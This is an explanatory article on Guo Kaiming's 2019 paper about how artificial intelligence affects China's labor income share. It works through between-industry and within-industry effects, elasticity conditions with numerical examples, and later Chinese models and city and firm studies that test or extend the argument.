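# Guo Kaiming's 2019 paper on artificial intelligence and China's labor income share

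## The question the paper asks and the ideas it uses

"Artificial Intelligence, Structural Transformation and Labor Share" is a 2019 paper by the Chinese economist Guo Kaiming on how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the division of national income between workers and the owners of capital. It appeared in the Chinese journal *Management World* (volume 35, issue 7, pages 60–77). Guo finds that AI can raise or lower the workers' share, depending on how industries differ in their use of AI and on how readily AI replaces older ways of producing. Researchers who cite the paper sometimes leave out these conditions. For example, Li, Yan and Pan (2023), in *人工智能、劳动力任务类型与城市规模工资溢价*, a study of city wages, cite Guo as finding simply that labor's share will fall.

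Guo studies the theory of structural transformation, the movement of workers, capital and output between industries as an economy develops. Sun Yat-sen University's staff page *GUO Kaiming* lists a doctorate from Peking University in 2012, work at Shenzhen's Development and Reform Commission, a lectureship at Jinan University and, from 2017, a post at Sun Yat-sen's Lingnan College. Guo wrote two earlier papers with Yan Se and Hang Jing on the causes of structural change in China. A research grant that began in 2019 supports research on how infrastructure investment affects industrial structure and the distribution of income. Pan, Gai and Hu (2026), in *人工智能、职业技能结构与产业结构转型*, cite Guo for the idea that AI resembles infrastructure because its benefits spill over into every industry. A power grid, for example, serves both steelworks and hospitals but benefits steelworks more, and such differences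 can make some industries grow relative to others.

### Labor's share in China

The labor income share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. The share describes how income is divided before taxes and benefits, which economists call primary distribution, and the Chinese government officially aims to raise it. Song, Nameiya and colleagues (2024) argue that a low share leaves households with little to spend, which helps to keep China dependent on investment and exports. The concern extends beyond China. He and Mao (2025), in *人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额*, cite an International Labour Organization estimate that the global share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022.

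China's labor income share fell for years and then partly recovered. Lu, Cui and Wang (2023), in *自动化技术、结构转型与中国收入分配格局的演化*, use a model fitted to official data on wages, employment and output to calculate a share of 77.5 percent in 2000, 59.6 percent in 2012 and 66 percent in 2020. They compare these figures with a series by Liu Changgeng and Bai Yuanjie, who adjusted earlier methods of measurement and got 74.9 percent in 1998, 62 percent in 2007 and 69.4 percent in 2020. Both series show a fall and a partial recovery, but their low points are five years apart.

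The level of China's labor income share is much less certain than its trend. Song and colleagues describe a long decline with a slight rise after 2010, and say the share has always been below the international average. This is hard to reconcile with figures of 66 or 69 percent, which would be high for most countries. The most likely explanation is that the studies measure different things.

The measured labor income share can depend heavily on how statisticians treat the income of the self-employed. A woman who runs a noodle shop with her own labor and equipment earns partly a wage and partly a return on the equipment, and her accounts don't separate the two. Suppose that out of every 100 yuan of national income, employees earn 50, companies keep 30 as profit, and the self-employed make 20. The labor income share is 70 percent if statisticians treat all self-employed income as labor income,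 50 percent if they treat it all as profit, and 62.5 percent if they divide it in the same proportions as the rest of the economy.

The convention also affects the trend. When a farmer whose whole income counted as labor income leaves for a factory, where part of the value produced goes to the owner, the measured labor share falls even if the farmer is now better paid. This could matter a good deal in China, where so many people have left farming. Lu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by excluding agriculture. They divide the rest of the economy into services and "manufacturing", which covers the whole industrial sector, including mining and construction. Their percentages are therefore not strictly shares of national income.

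### Shifts between industries and changes inside them

Everything later in Guo's argument rests on a piece of accounting. Value added is what an industry's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it bought from others. Then:

national labor income share = sum over industries of (industry's share in total value added × industry's own labor income share)

The national labor income share can therefore change in only two ways. Industries with high or low labor income shares can grow or shrink relative to the others (the between-industry effect), or the shares within industries can change (the within-industry effect).

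Suppose manufacturing pays 50 percent of its income to workers, services pay 70 percent, and each makes up half the economy. Labor's share of national income is then 60 percent. If services grow to three fifths of the economy, the national share rises to 62 percent, even though the share within each industry hasn't changed. If machines also push the share down to 45 percent in manufacturing and 68 percent in services, the national share falls to 58.8 percent. The between-industry effect added 2 percentage points, and the within-industry effect subtracted 3.2.

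Lu and colleagues write the same split for small changes:

change in labor income share = −(αₛ − αₘ) dφₛ − (φₘ dαₘ + φₛ dαₛ)

Here φ is a sector's share of output, α is the share of its income that goes to capital, and the subscripts stand for services and manufacturing. If the two sectors pay the same share of their income to capital, αₛ equals αₘ and the first term disappears. Structural transformation then doesn't change the national share. AI can change the national share through the between-industry effect only if it moves activity between industries that pay different shares of their income to labor.

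In China, services have the higher labor income share in Lu and colleagues' calculations, and they grew from 39.8 percent of output in 2000 to 54.5 percent in 2020. On its own, that growth should have raised the national share throughout the period. The national share fell for the first part of the period, so labor's share must have fallen within industries by more than the growth of services could offset. This arithmetic can't show why either effect occurred, and a single cause such as AI may drive both.

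### Two kinds of elasticity

To work out these two effects of AI, Guo needs to know how strongly industries respond to it. An elasticity measures such a response as the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent.

Output elasticity measures how much output changes, in percentage terms, when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If a bakery adds 10 percent to its oven capacity, changes nothing else, and bakes 3 percent more bread, the output elasticity of ovens is 0.3. The output elasticity of AI is the same ratio with AI as the input, and it need not be the same in banking and bricklaying. The simplest textbook description of production is the Cobb–Douglas function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α is the output elasticity of capital, and in competitive markets it is also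 capital's share of income.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs or two products when their relative price changes. It determines whether buyers spend more or less on the one that has become cheaper, relative to the other. If margarine becomes 10 percent cheaper compared with butter and shoppers buy 20 percent more margarine for each pack of butter, the elasticity is about 2. Shoppers now spend more on margarine relative to butter, because the extra quantity outweighs the lower price. If yeast becomes 10 percent cheaper compared with flour, a baker following a recipe uses perhaps 2 percent more yeast for the same amount of flour. The elasticity is then about 0.2, and the baker spends less on yeast relative to flour. When the elasticity is exactly one, relative spending does not change.

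The same reasoning applies to whole industries. In Pan and colleagues' model, household spending on manufactured goods relative to services is proportional to the relative price of manufactures raised to the power 1 − ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. They set ε to 0.6 to match the decline of manufacturing employment in China between 2010 and 2023. With that value, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of manufactures lowers spending on them relative to services by about 4 percent. Manufacturing's share of the economy's income therefore falls even as it becomes more productive and produces more goods.

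Lu and colleagues set the corresponding elasticity at 3, so the same fall in price would raise relative spending on manufactures by about 23 percent. They report that values below one do not reproduce the recovery in China's labor income share well. The direction of the between-industry effect depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. Two recent models of China use values on opposite sides of one, so it seems fair to treat the question as open.

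Substitution inside production is a separate matter, and at least one study estimates it directly for China. *The Future of Labor* (2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used differences in automation subsidies across regions and industries under the "Made in China 2025" program. Its preferred estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and automation capital is 3.8, which means that one can very easily replace the other. However, the estimate applies only to firms that had already chosen to automate, and the machinery they bought is not the same as AI in general.

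Guo has also applied this pair of ideas to tax cuts. In *减税降费与产业结构变迁*, Guo and Gong (2023) trace the effect of lower taxes through substitution between capital and labor within industries and substitution between the products of different industries. They argue that when substitution is easy within industries or difficult between products, tax cuts raise manufacturing's share of real output, while services gain in employment and in output at current prices.

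### Why economists disagreed in 2018 and 2019

In a review published the same year as Guo's paper, Lu and Zhou (2019) write that economists became interested in AI mainly because the labor income share had fallen in recent decades. Sachs notes in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income* that most accounts attributed the decline to automation, but that growing monopoly power, weaker American unions and global trade were also possible causes. If several causes contributed, the past decline was weak evidence of how AI would affect the labor income share.

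Theory did not settle the question either. In their survey of AI and inequality, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等*, Li and Wang (2026) describe an early model by Joseph Zeira from 1998 in which machines take over the production of one good after another. Each takeover raises capital's exponent α, so labor's share keeps falling. But the shares of labor and capital had been roughly stable over the long run of economic growth, despite a great deal of automation.

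*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. It explains the stability of labor's share with a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that the tasks that make up production can't easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks very cheap, firms can't simply do more of those and drop the rest, so the tasks that still need people become scarce and expensive. Cheap computing doesn't remove the need for nurses, for example, so a growing part of spending goes to them. This slows the fall in labor's share and can keep it well above zero.

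Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added a different counterweight, the creation of new work. Their model is the main point of comparison for Guo's. Production consists of a range of tasks numbered from N − 1 to N, in an order that puts the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Firms use machines up to a point I* and people above it. In a simplified version that Li and Wang set out, the result is very short:

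labor income share = N − I*

If tasks run from 0 to 1 and machines do all those up to 0.4, workers receive 0.6 of income. If automation moves the boundary to 0.5, machines take over another tenth of the tasks and workers' share drops to 0.5. If new kinds of work then extend the range to 1.1 while the oldest tasks, those below 0.1, fall out of use, the share returns to 0.6. Automation lowers labor's share and new tasks raise it, so the outcome depends on which happens faster. It is therefore misleading to cite Acemoglu and Restrepo for a simple prediction of decline, as Li, Yan and Pan do when they cite them together with Guo.

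The first Chinese evidence was also divided. Hui (2022), in *人工智能与劳动收入份额*, points out that the labor income share equals the average wage divided by output per worker, so it rises only when wages grow faster than productivity. In a 2019 survey of Guangdong firms, which Hui reviews, Yu Lingzheng and colleagues found that robots raised wages but raised productivity more, so the share fell. In a 2018 study, Shen Guangjun and Liu Chao found a higher share in firms that actively used information technology. Huang, Hu and Dong (2019), in *The macroeconomic consequences of artificial intelligence*, present a model in which AI capital raises wages, but whether it raises labor's share depends on how output changes.

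Newer theory has widened the range of possible outcomes. In a 2024 model covered by Li and Wang's survey, Jones and Liu distinguish two meanings of "more AI." Capital's share rises if machines take over more tasks, but falls if they get better at the tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap. Trammell and Korinek (2026) consider AI that can replace labor broadly, in which case labor's share could approach zero. Li and Wang conclude that AI's effect has no single direction.

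They also note a gap in this research, which covers how firms produce in much more detail than what people buy. As incomes rise, households spend more on health care, education and entertainment, which need many workers, and this can offset some of the job losses in factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo's basic model has one final product, so no industry can gain customers at another's expense. Guo's model allows such shifts between industries, so the national labor income share can change even when the share within each industry stays the same.

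## The conditions under which labor's share rises or falls

Guo uses a general equilibrium model, which determines the prices, wages and quantities of all industries together. When one industry adopts AI, its product becomes cheaper, customers divide their spending among industries differently, and workers and equipment move to wherever they earn more.

Guo models AI as AI services, an infrastructure-like input that every industry uses. Growth can come from more AI services, such as those from a new data center, or from AI-augmenting technology, such as a better algorithm on the same computers, which makes each unit of AI more productive. Guo traces the effects to differences between industries in the output elasticity of AI and in the elasticity of substitution between AI and traditional production (ordinary work with ordinary equipment).

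A simplified model shows why these differences matter. Its equations and numbers are illustrations, not Guo's own. An industry's output Y is:

Y = [a·(B·M)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

M is the quantity of AI services, B is AI-augmenting technology, and X is traditional production by workers and equipment. The weight a reflects how much an industry relies on AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and traditional production. Industries differ in a, σ and X, but have the same B and M because they all use the same AI. B and M are always multiplied together, so doubling either one has the same effect on output.

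### Differences in how much AI raises output

The simplest case is σ = 1, where the output elasticity of AI, written η, stays constant as AI grows. One percent more AI then raises an industry's output by η percent. The product of the industry with the higher η becomes cheaper relative to other products. Whether customers then spend more or less on it depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the industries' products. For small changes, and if relative prices follow relative productivity:

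% change in spending on industry 1 relative to industry 2 = (ε − 1) × (η₁ − η₂) × % change in AI

The industry that gains more from AI shrinks as a share of the economy when ε is below one and grows when ε is above one. The national labor income share then moves toward the labor share of whichever industry is growing.

η may differ between industries partly because their workers do different tasks. In the model by Pan and colleagues, AI helps most with routine skills (with an effect strength of 0.8), less with cognitive skills (0.4) and least with social skills (0.2). Routine skills have a weight of 78.7 percent in manufacturing labor and 40.2 percent in service labor. These values imply an initial output elasticity of about 0.69 in manufacturing and 0.49 in services. However, Pan and colleagues chose the three strengths to represent current AI and did not estimate them. Their model also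 leaves out capital, so it can show jobs moving between industries but not a change in labor's share of income.

The ranking could easily be reversed, with services gaining more than manufacturing. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 American industries and find the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in activities that depend on manual tasks. This seems plausible for AI that works mainly with text and code, whereas Pan and colleagues start from industrial robots. If services do gain more, every prediction based on a higher η in manufacturing changes sign.

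### Differences in how easily AI replaces older methods

Two industries can gain equally from AI today and still respond very differently as it grows. A translation agency can hand whole documents to AI. A removals firm can use AI to plan routes and prepare quotes, but people still have to carry the furniture. In the simplified model, the output elasticity of AI follows this rule:

η/(1−η) = [a/(1−a)] × (B·M/X)^((σ−1)/σ)

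When AI grows relative to traditional production, η rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Suppose that η starts at 0.2 in both the translation and removals industries, that σ is 2 in translation and 0.5 in removals, and that traditional production stays the same. A survey of the gains from AI at the start would find no difference between the two industries. The first doubling of AI raises output by 17 percent in translation and 11 percent in removals. η is then 0.26 in translation and 0.11 in removals, so the second doubling raises output by a further 23 percent and 6 percent. Output in removals can never be more than 25 percent above its starting level, however much AI the industry uses, because it still needs people to carry things.

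Workers and equipment also move between the industries. One percent more AI raises what an extra unit of traditional production adds to output by η/σ percent. It also raises the industry's output by η percent, which pushes down the relative price of its product by η/ε percent. Workers and equipment therefore move into industry 1 if:

η₁(1/σ₁ − 1/ε) > η₂(1/σ₂ − 1/ε)

This inequality combines the two differences that Guo identifies. If σ is one in both industries, workers leave the industry with the higher η when ε is below one and enter it when ε is above one. If η is the same in both, workers move to the industry where substitution is harder, whatever the value of ε, so some translators in the example would become movers.

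The movement can also reverse. If ε is 3, workers at first move from translation to removals. After three doublings of AI, η has risen to about 0.41 in translation and fallen to 0.03 in removals, and by the inequality workers then move back to translation. If ε is 0.5, this reversal never happens. Evidence from the early years of AI may therefore be a poor guide to its later effect on industrial structure, even if the model is right.

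### Labor's share inside an industry

AI can also change how each industry divides its income. Suppose AI's owners receive its marginal product, so that η is also AI's share of the industry's income, and workers receive 60 percent of the rest. Labor's share starts at 48 percent in both translation and removals. After AI doubles for the first time, labor's share falls to about 44 percent in translation and rises to about 53 percent in removals.

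This result holds only if someone collects the income that AI generates. The comparison with infrastructure doesn't show whether anyone does, since some roads charge tolls and others are free. If AI were free, and competition passed the whole gain on to customers, workers would keep 60 percent in both industries, and only the between-industry effect would remain. The example also assumes that AI replaces workers and equipment equally well. If it mainly replaces workers, the 60 percent will fall too.

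The table shows which way labor's share moves in the simplified model. The first four rows apply when labor's share within each industry is fixed and services pay more of their income to labor than manufacturing does, as they do in recent calculations for China. The last two rows apply when the size of each industry is fixed and the owners of AI collect the income it generates.

| Condition | What happens as AI grows | National labor income share |
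|---|---|---|
| AI raises output more in manufacturing; ε below one | Services gain share of spending | Rises |
| AI raises output more in manufacturing; ε above one | Manufacturing gains share of spending | Falls |
| AI raises output more in services; ε below one | Manufacturing gains share of spending | Falls |
| AI raises output more in services; ε above one | Services gain share of spending | Rises |
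| AI replaces traditional production easily; σ above one | AI takes a growing part of industry income | Falls |
| AI replaces traditional production poorly; σ below one | AI takes a shrinking part of industry income | Rises |

Several of these conditions can hold at once and pull in opposite directions. The outcome then depends on the size of each effect.

### A worked example

This example is also illustrative and does not come from Guo. Manufacturing and services each produce half of value added. Labor receives 40 percent of income in manufacturing and 50 percent in services, so the national labor income share is 45 percent. The output elasticity of AI is 0.3 in manufacturing and 0.1 in services. AI input then doubles. The example assumes that relative prices follow relative productivity, ignoring some smaller price changes as workers and equipment move.

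Productivity in manufacturing rises by a factor of 2^(0.3−0.1), or about 1.15, relative to services. The relative price of manufactures therefore falls by about 13 percent. If ε is 0.5, spending on manufactures falls by nearly 7 percent relative to spending on services, and manufacturing's share of value added drops from 50 to about 48.3 percent. The national labor share becomes:

0.483 × 40% + 0.517 × 50% ≈ 45.2%

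If ε is 1.5, manufacturing grows to about 51.7 percent of value added, and the national labor share falls to about 44.8 percent. The labor share also falls to 44.8 percent if ε is 0.5 but the output elasticities are swapped, so that services gain more from AI.

These shifts are small because the between-industry effect is the change in an industry's weight multiplied by the gap between the two labor shares, here 1.7 percentage points times 0.1, or 0.17 points. For the national labor share to rise by a full point, manufacturing would have to shrink to 40 percent of the economy. With constant elasticities and an ε of 0.5, this would take a nearly sixtyfold increase in AI.

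A small change inside manufacturing can outweigh the shift between industries. If labor's share in manufacturing drops from 40 to 39 percent while ε is 0.5, the national share falls by about 0.3 points instead of rising by 0.2. A drop of less than 0.4 points in manufacturing would cancel the rise. The within-industry effect seems likely to determine whether the national share rises or falls, unless industries differ much more in their labor shares than they do here.

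Dividing the economy more finely could reveal larger differences. In *The Effects of Sectoral TFP on China's Structural Transformation and Growth*, Chen and Guo compare high-technology with traditional manufacturing and newer with traditional services. They find that productivity growth, capital and employment often differ more within these broad sectors than between them. AI could therefore shift much activity from one kind of factory to another without changing the size of manufacturing as a whole.

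### The same reasoning applied to tax cuts

Guo and Gong's model of tax cuts contains a very similar condition. It has two industries that use capital and labor, and taxes fall more in one than in the other. If taxes on labor fall more in manufacturing, workers move there. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one in both industries, capital moves to manufacturing only when ε is above one.

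When ε is below one, the share of total spending that goes to manufactures falls as they become cheaper, so manufacturing needs less capital. Guo and Gong also replace capital and labor in the model with high-skilled and low-skilled workers and get a condition of the same form.

In the paper's simulations, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25 in manufacturing and 0.75 in services. The elasticity between the two sectors' products, ε, is 0.25, based on estimates by Berthold Herrendorf and colleagues that the products of different industries are close to perfect complements. In one simulation, the tax burden on capital income in manufacturing goes from well above that in services to well below it. Manufacturing's share of the country's capital rises by 13.1 percentage points and its share of real output by 4.2 points. Yet services' share of employment rises by 11.3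 points and their share of output at current prices by 12.5 points.

A second simulation cuts taxes on labor more in services than in manufacturing. Services' share of employment rises by 18.5 percentage points and their share of real output by 2.7 points, but manufacturing's share of output at current prices rises by 8.0 points. In both simulations, the industry with the larger tax cut gains share in real output but loses share at current prices.

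The simulated tax changes are very large, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. In the first simulation, the cost that taxes add to capital in manufacturing, relative to services, falls by two thirds.

The effect of AI also depends heavily on the chosen product elasticity. In the worked example, the national labor share rises to 45.3 percent with Guo and Gong's value of 0.25, but falls to 44.3 percent with a value of 3, which another recent model of China uses.

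Guo and Gong also study how tax cuts affect demand. Tax cuts raise household income, and richer households spend a larger share of it on high-quality goods and services. In their simulation, households' share of national income rises from 60 to 90 percent, and these products' share of total spending rises by 16.0 percentage points. Only 3.5 of those points come from households being richer. The other 12.5 arise because tax cuts shift income from the government to households, which buy more of these products than the government does. If AI raises incomes without such a transfer, only the smaller effect, from households being richer, should apply.

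### Citations of the paper as a forecast of decline

In Guo's paper, labor's share falls only under particular combinations of elasticities and rises under others. The paper therefore does not support the simple prediction of decline that Li, Yan and Pan attribute to it.

A forecast that labor's share will decline could still be correct. Guo's conditions could support it if combined with evidence that AI replaces Chinese workers easily, or that it raises output most in industries with high labor shares whose products have few substitutes. The forecast would then depend on that evidence as much as on Guo's theory, so citing Guo alone would be insufficient.

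Pan and colleagues cite the paper more accurately. They use it, along with work by Aghion and colleagues, to support the claim that AI changes the structure of the economy because its effects differ between industries and stages of production. They don't attribute a forecast for labor's share to it.

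## How robust and how testable the conditions are

Guo's conditions are based on elasticities that differ between industries. If firms can reorganize their work, those elasticities may depend on wages and the price of machines. Three later models of China's economy change the assumptions around these conditions, which changes some of the conclusions.

### When firms choose how much to automate

Lu and colleagues let firms decide which tasks to automate. Production in manufacturing and services consists of tasks that run from simple to complex, and people's advantage over machines grows with complexity. Firms use machines for every task up to the point where a machine and a worker cost the same for the same output:

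w/R = λ·α^c

Here w is the wage, R is the cost of capital, λ is the skill of the sector's workers, and c measures how fast people's advantage over machines grows as tasks become more complex. The fraction of tasks that machines do, α, is also capital's share of the sector's income. Rising wages lead firms to automate more, which lowers labor's share, while better skills have the opposite effect.

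This choice makes substitution easier. If α were fixed, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor would be one. When firms can also move tasks from people to machines, the equations imply:

elasticity of substitution = 1 + 1/[c × (1 − α)]

This is always above one. With Lu and colleagues' average of 1.22 for c and their calculated capital share of 34 percent for 2020, it is about 2.2. Cheaper capital therefore always lowers labor's share within a sector, and machines can't be poor substitutes for people. That seems reasonable for robots that take over whole tasks, but less so for AI that helps people with tasks they keep. It also means an estimate from the first years of a technology, before firms have reorganized, may be much too low for the long run.

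In their calculations, automation lowered labor's share by 19.0 percentage points between 2000 and 2012, while structural transformation raised it by 1.1. In the recovery up to 2020, structural transformation added 4.2 points and changes within the two sectors added 2.2.

These figures fit Guo's distinction between the two effects, but they are weak evidence about automation and even weaker evidence about AI. Lu and colleagues infer the split from wages, employment and output, without data on robots or software. They call any change in labor's share within a sector "automation", so the term would also cover a fall in labor's share that occurred because companies gained market power and kept more of their income as profit.

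Their forecast also depends heavily on their product elasticity of 3. If capital grows by 5 percent a year and nothing else changes, labor's share falls from 66 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2050. A shift toward manufacturing accounts for 11.2 points of the fall, and they report that this shift reverses when the elasticity is below one.

### A model in which labor's share falls

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *企业数字化转型、岗位结构变迁与要素收入分配*, derive a fall in labor's share from elasticity conditions much like Guo's. In their model, digital technology makes capital more productive. Production workers and capital make goods, while service workers and capital provide services. Labor's share falls in both sectors if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one in each.

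They conclude that the national share must then fall too, however the sizes of the sectors change, but that doesn't quite follow. If labor's share drops from 50 to 49 percent in manufacturing and from 70 to 69 percent in services, while services grow from half of the economy to three fifths, the national share rises from 60 to 61 percent.

In their simulations, the fall within sectors is the larger effect. They set the elasticity of substitution at 1.5 for goods and 1.2 for services, and the elasticity between the two products at 0.5, based on earlier research rather than their own estimates. Over 50 periods, with workers free to change sectors, labor's share falls by 12.6 points if digital technology improves by 1 percent per period and by 18.0 points if it improves by 3 percent. Part of both declines comes from the accumulation of ordinary capital, so the difference of 5.4 points is a better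 measure of digital technology's effect.

Song, Huang and colleagues then vary four of the model's parameters and still find a fall. But both elasticities of substitution between capital and labor stay at or above one in every check, so the checks don't test the most important assumption.

### AI that does office work

The industries that gain most from AI could also change. Li and Wang note that earlier technologies mainly replaced physical and rule-based work, while generative AI has moved into cognitive work on a large scale. Pan and colleagues simulate such a change. In their more far-reaching scenario, the strength of AI's effect rises over 30 years from 0.4 to 0.9 for cognitive skills, from 0.2 to 0.5 for social skills, and from 0.8 to 1 for routine skills.

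Manufacturing's share of employment then falls by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 15.4 points if the strengths stay as they are. Cognitive skills' share of employment falls by 1.8 points instead of rising by 4.9. AI still affects routine skills most throughout, so the scenario slows the movement out of manufacturing without reversing it.

Their numbers also show what a reversal would take. With the mix of skills they use for 2010, the gap between the output elasticities of AI in the two sectors is:

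manufacturing minus services = 0.385 × routine − 0.144 × cognitive − 0.241 × social

The three words stand for the strength of AI's effect on each skill. If the routine effect is 0.8 and the social effect is 0.2, the cognitive effect must exceed 1.8 for services to gain more than manufacturing, so a reversal looks unlikely.

But the result depends heavily on how Pan and colleagues sort jobs. They put routine office work and routine manual work in the same category, although a program that fills in invoices can't tighten bolts. For example, AI's effect might be 0.8 on routine office work but only 0.4 on routine manual work. If all routine work in manufacturing were manual, while half of it in services were office work, the output elasticity of AI would be about 0.38 in manufacturing and 0.41 in services, which reverses the ranking.

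These last figures are only an illustration, but a reversal seems quite plausible for AI that mainly does office and software work, and such a reversal would agree with Filippucci and colleagues' projections for American industries. The between-industry effect on labor's share would then change sign, although AI that ran factory robots well could change it back.

The elasticity of substitution may change at the same time. He and Mao assume that AI is a good substitute for low-skilled workers but a poor one for highly skilled workers. They add that generative AI may have made highly skilled workers easier to replace since 2023. An accountant who once used AI to check figures may now compete with AI that prepares the whole report.

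### What a direct test would need

A direct test of Guo's conditions requires each industry's output elasticity of AI, its elasticity of substitution between AI and older methods, and its labor share, as well as the elasticity of substitution between products. Song, Huang and colleagues observe that research in Guo's tradition has concentrated on theory and lacks econometric testing. Their study, like the other Chinese studies considered here, doesn't estimate the two AI elasticities for each industry.

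The closest evidence is the subsidy-based estimate in *The Future of Labor*. It is a single figure for automation equipment, but the same method could work for AI if otherwise similar firms faced different AI prices.

AI is hard to measure. Li and Wang note that patents record research rather than use, and that job advertisements don't show whom firms already employ. They also describe an index by Zhang Dandan and colleagues, who matched about 1.25 million Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to a list of 2,087 work activities. An AI system then scored how far a language model could take over each activity. Such an index could help to rank Chinese industries by their exposure to AI, but it doesn't measure output elasticity, because it shows what AI could do and not how much more an industry would produce.

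Even good data on AI use might not be enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution. If AI's share of an industry's income rises as the industry uses more of it, the reason may be that AI easily replaces older methods, or that new software has made AI useful for more of the work. Without an outside change in the price of AI, such as a subsidy, both explanations can fit the same data.

### Evidence from Chinese cities

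The study closest to Guo's question is *人工智能如何影响劳动收入份额* by Zheng, Wang and Zhang (2024), who use data on Chinese cities and firms from 2010 to 2021. They find that AI raises labor's share at both the city and firm level. In cities, it does so partly by upgrading the industrial structure, which in Chinese research usually means a shift toward services or more advanced industries. The effect is stronger in large cities and in cities with skilled workers and strong labor protection.

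This is evidence for a between-industry effect, but it fits two opposite sets of conditions. Services would grow if AI raised output more in manufacturing and the two products were poor substitutes, or if AI raised output more in services and they were good substitutes. If AI caused the shift, the finding counts against the other two combinations, in which manufacturing would have grown.

Hui also finds a rise in the labor share, in a panel of 287 cities from 2005 to 2018. Hui measures AI by the number of patents that mention machine learning or deep learning, 21,118 in all. A 1 percent increase in patents is associated with a labor share that is 0.060 percent higher overall, 0.032 percent higher in manufacturing and 0.087 percent higher in services. These are percentages of the share itself, so a doubling of patents would raise an overall share of 50 percent to about 52 percent.

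The overall effect lies between the effects in manufacturing and services, so changes within the two sectors could explain all of it without any movement between them.

These estimates warrant caution. Only 593 of nearly 4,000 city-years have a value for the AI measure. The typical labor share in the data is about 12 percent of a city's output, far below the 60 to 70 percent in national estimates. This is probably because the wage figures leave out many workers. The highest labor share in the data is more than 700 percent, which is impossible.

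Hui attributes the rise in labor's share to wages responding to AI sooner than productivity does. After five years, productivity has also risen, and the effect on labor's share is no longer statistically significant. But the five-year estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original one.

The wage part of this explanation has some support. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) find in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* that wages in a Chinese city are about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for every 1,000 additional advertisements for AI jobs. Women gain, mostly in service-oriented jobs, while there is no measurable effect for men.

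### Evidence from Chinese firms

Studies of listed companies disagree even about whether AI raises or lowers labor's share of income. He and Mao find a fall. Zeng and Zhao (2025), in *人工智能发展对企业劳动收入份额的影响*, find a rise among companies in the government's AI pilot zones, and Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, find a rise among companies that write more about AI in their annual reports. Song, Huang and colleagues find a fall, but they measure digital technology in general.

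| Study | Sample | Measure of technology | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Mao | 29,467 company-years, 2012–2022 | AI patents, identified with a language model | Falls by 0.2 points for a typical (one standard deviation) difference in AI; average share 14.6% |
| Song, Huang and colleagues | 22,717 company-years, 2007–2021 | Digital inputs, from industry and company data | Falls by 10.2 points per unit of the digital index |
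| Zeng and Zhao | Non-financial companies, 2016–2022 | Creation of AI pilot zones | Rises |
| Zhu and colleagues | 34,105 company-years, 2008–2022 | AI terms in annual reports | Rises by a reported 2.3 points for a 10-point increase in AI intensity |

He and Mao's finding and Zeng and Zhao's could both be right, because a company's patents and a pilot zone are very different things. Zeng and Zhao attribute the rise to easier financing, more innovation and a better-qualified workforce, and a company could benefit from some of this without using much AI. He and Mao attribute the fall to market power, which lets companies charge more relative to their costs, so that profits outgrow wages. However, when they account for these markups, the estimated effect of AI shrinks only from 0.0024 to 0.0020, so market power explains about a sixth of it.

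The conflict with Zhu and colleagues is harder to explain, because He and Mao also tried counting AI terms in annual reports and still found a fall in labor's share. The size of the rise that Zhu and colleagues found is also hard to believe. If a 10-point increase means 0.1 on their logarithmic scale, a typical difference in AI use would raise labor's share by about 28 points, more than twice its average of 13 percent.

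Zhu and colleagues; He and Mao; and Song, Huang and colleagues all divide payments to employees by revenue, which is not quite the labor income share. A company that starts making parts it used to buy will pay more wages out of the same revenue, even if workers and owners split its value added as before.

More importantly for Guo's argument, none of these results can test a condition about shifts between industries. Such a shift can change the national labor share even if no company changes how it divides its income, in which case a study that follows each company over time will find no effect. Because He and Mao compare companies only with others in the same industry and year, their estimates exclude any change that affects a whole industry equally.

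Such studies measure only part of the within-industry effect. If companies with few workers take customers from competitors with many, labor's share in the industry falls even if it stays the same in every company. The studies offer some evidence on how easily AI replaces workers, but a fall in labor's share inside companies could come from easy substitution or from market power. The models by Lu and colleagues, Song, Huang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues leave out market power because they assume competitive markets. All four samples end by 2022, too early to show much about generative AI.

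### What would count against Guo's model

No finding about the direction of labor's share can contradict the statement that AI may raise or lower it. The conditions behind that statement are more specific, and they can fail if researchers measure the elasticities first and then check the prediction against other data. Several findings would count against the model:

- AI raises output more in manufacturing and the two products are poor substitutes, yet AI increases manufacturing's share of spending.
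- AI shifts activity between industries that have the same output elasticity of AI and the same elasticity of substitution.
- AI replaces older methods easily in an industry, yet its share of the industry's income shrinks as it becomes more plentiful.

A single failed prediction might only mean that another factor, such as trade or market power, had a larger effect. If the predictions kept failing after researchers had accounted for such factors, the model would be a poor guide to AI's effects, even if its mathematics were correct.

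The test is weak if researchers choose the elasticities to fit the outcome. Lu and colleagues chose a product elasticity of 3 and Pan and colleagues chose 0.6, both at least partly to match past changes in China's economy. Both models can reproduce the growth of services, although their elasticities imply opposite responses to a change in prices.

Trade, which neither model includes, may explain some of the difference. Chinese households may not buy many more washing machines when the price falls, but foreign customers can easily switch from another country's machines to Chinese ones. An elasticity that includes exports could therefore be well above one even if the elasticity for Chinese households is below one.

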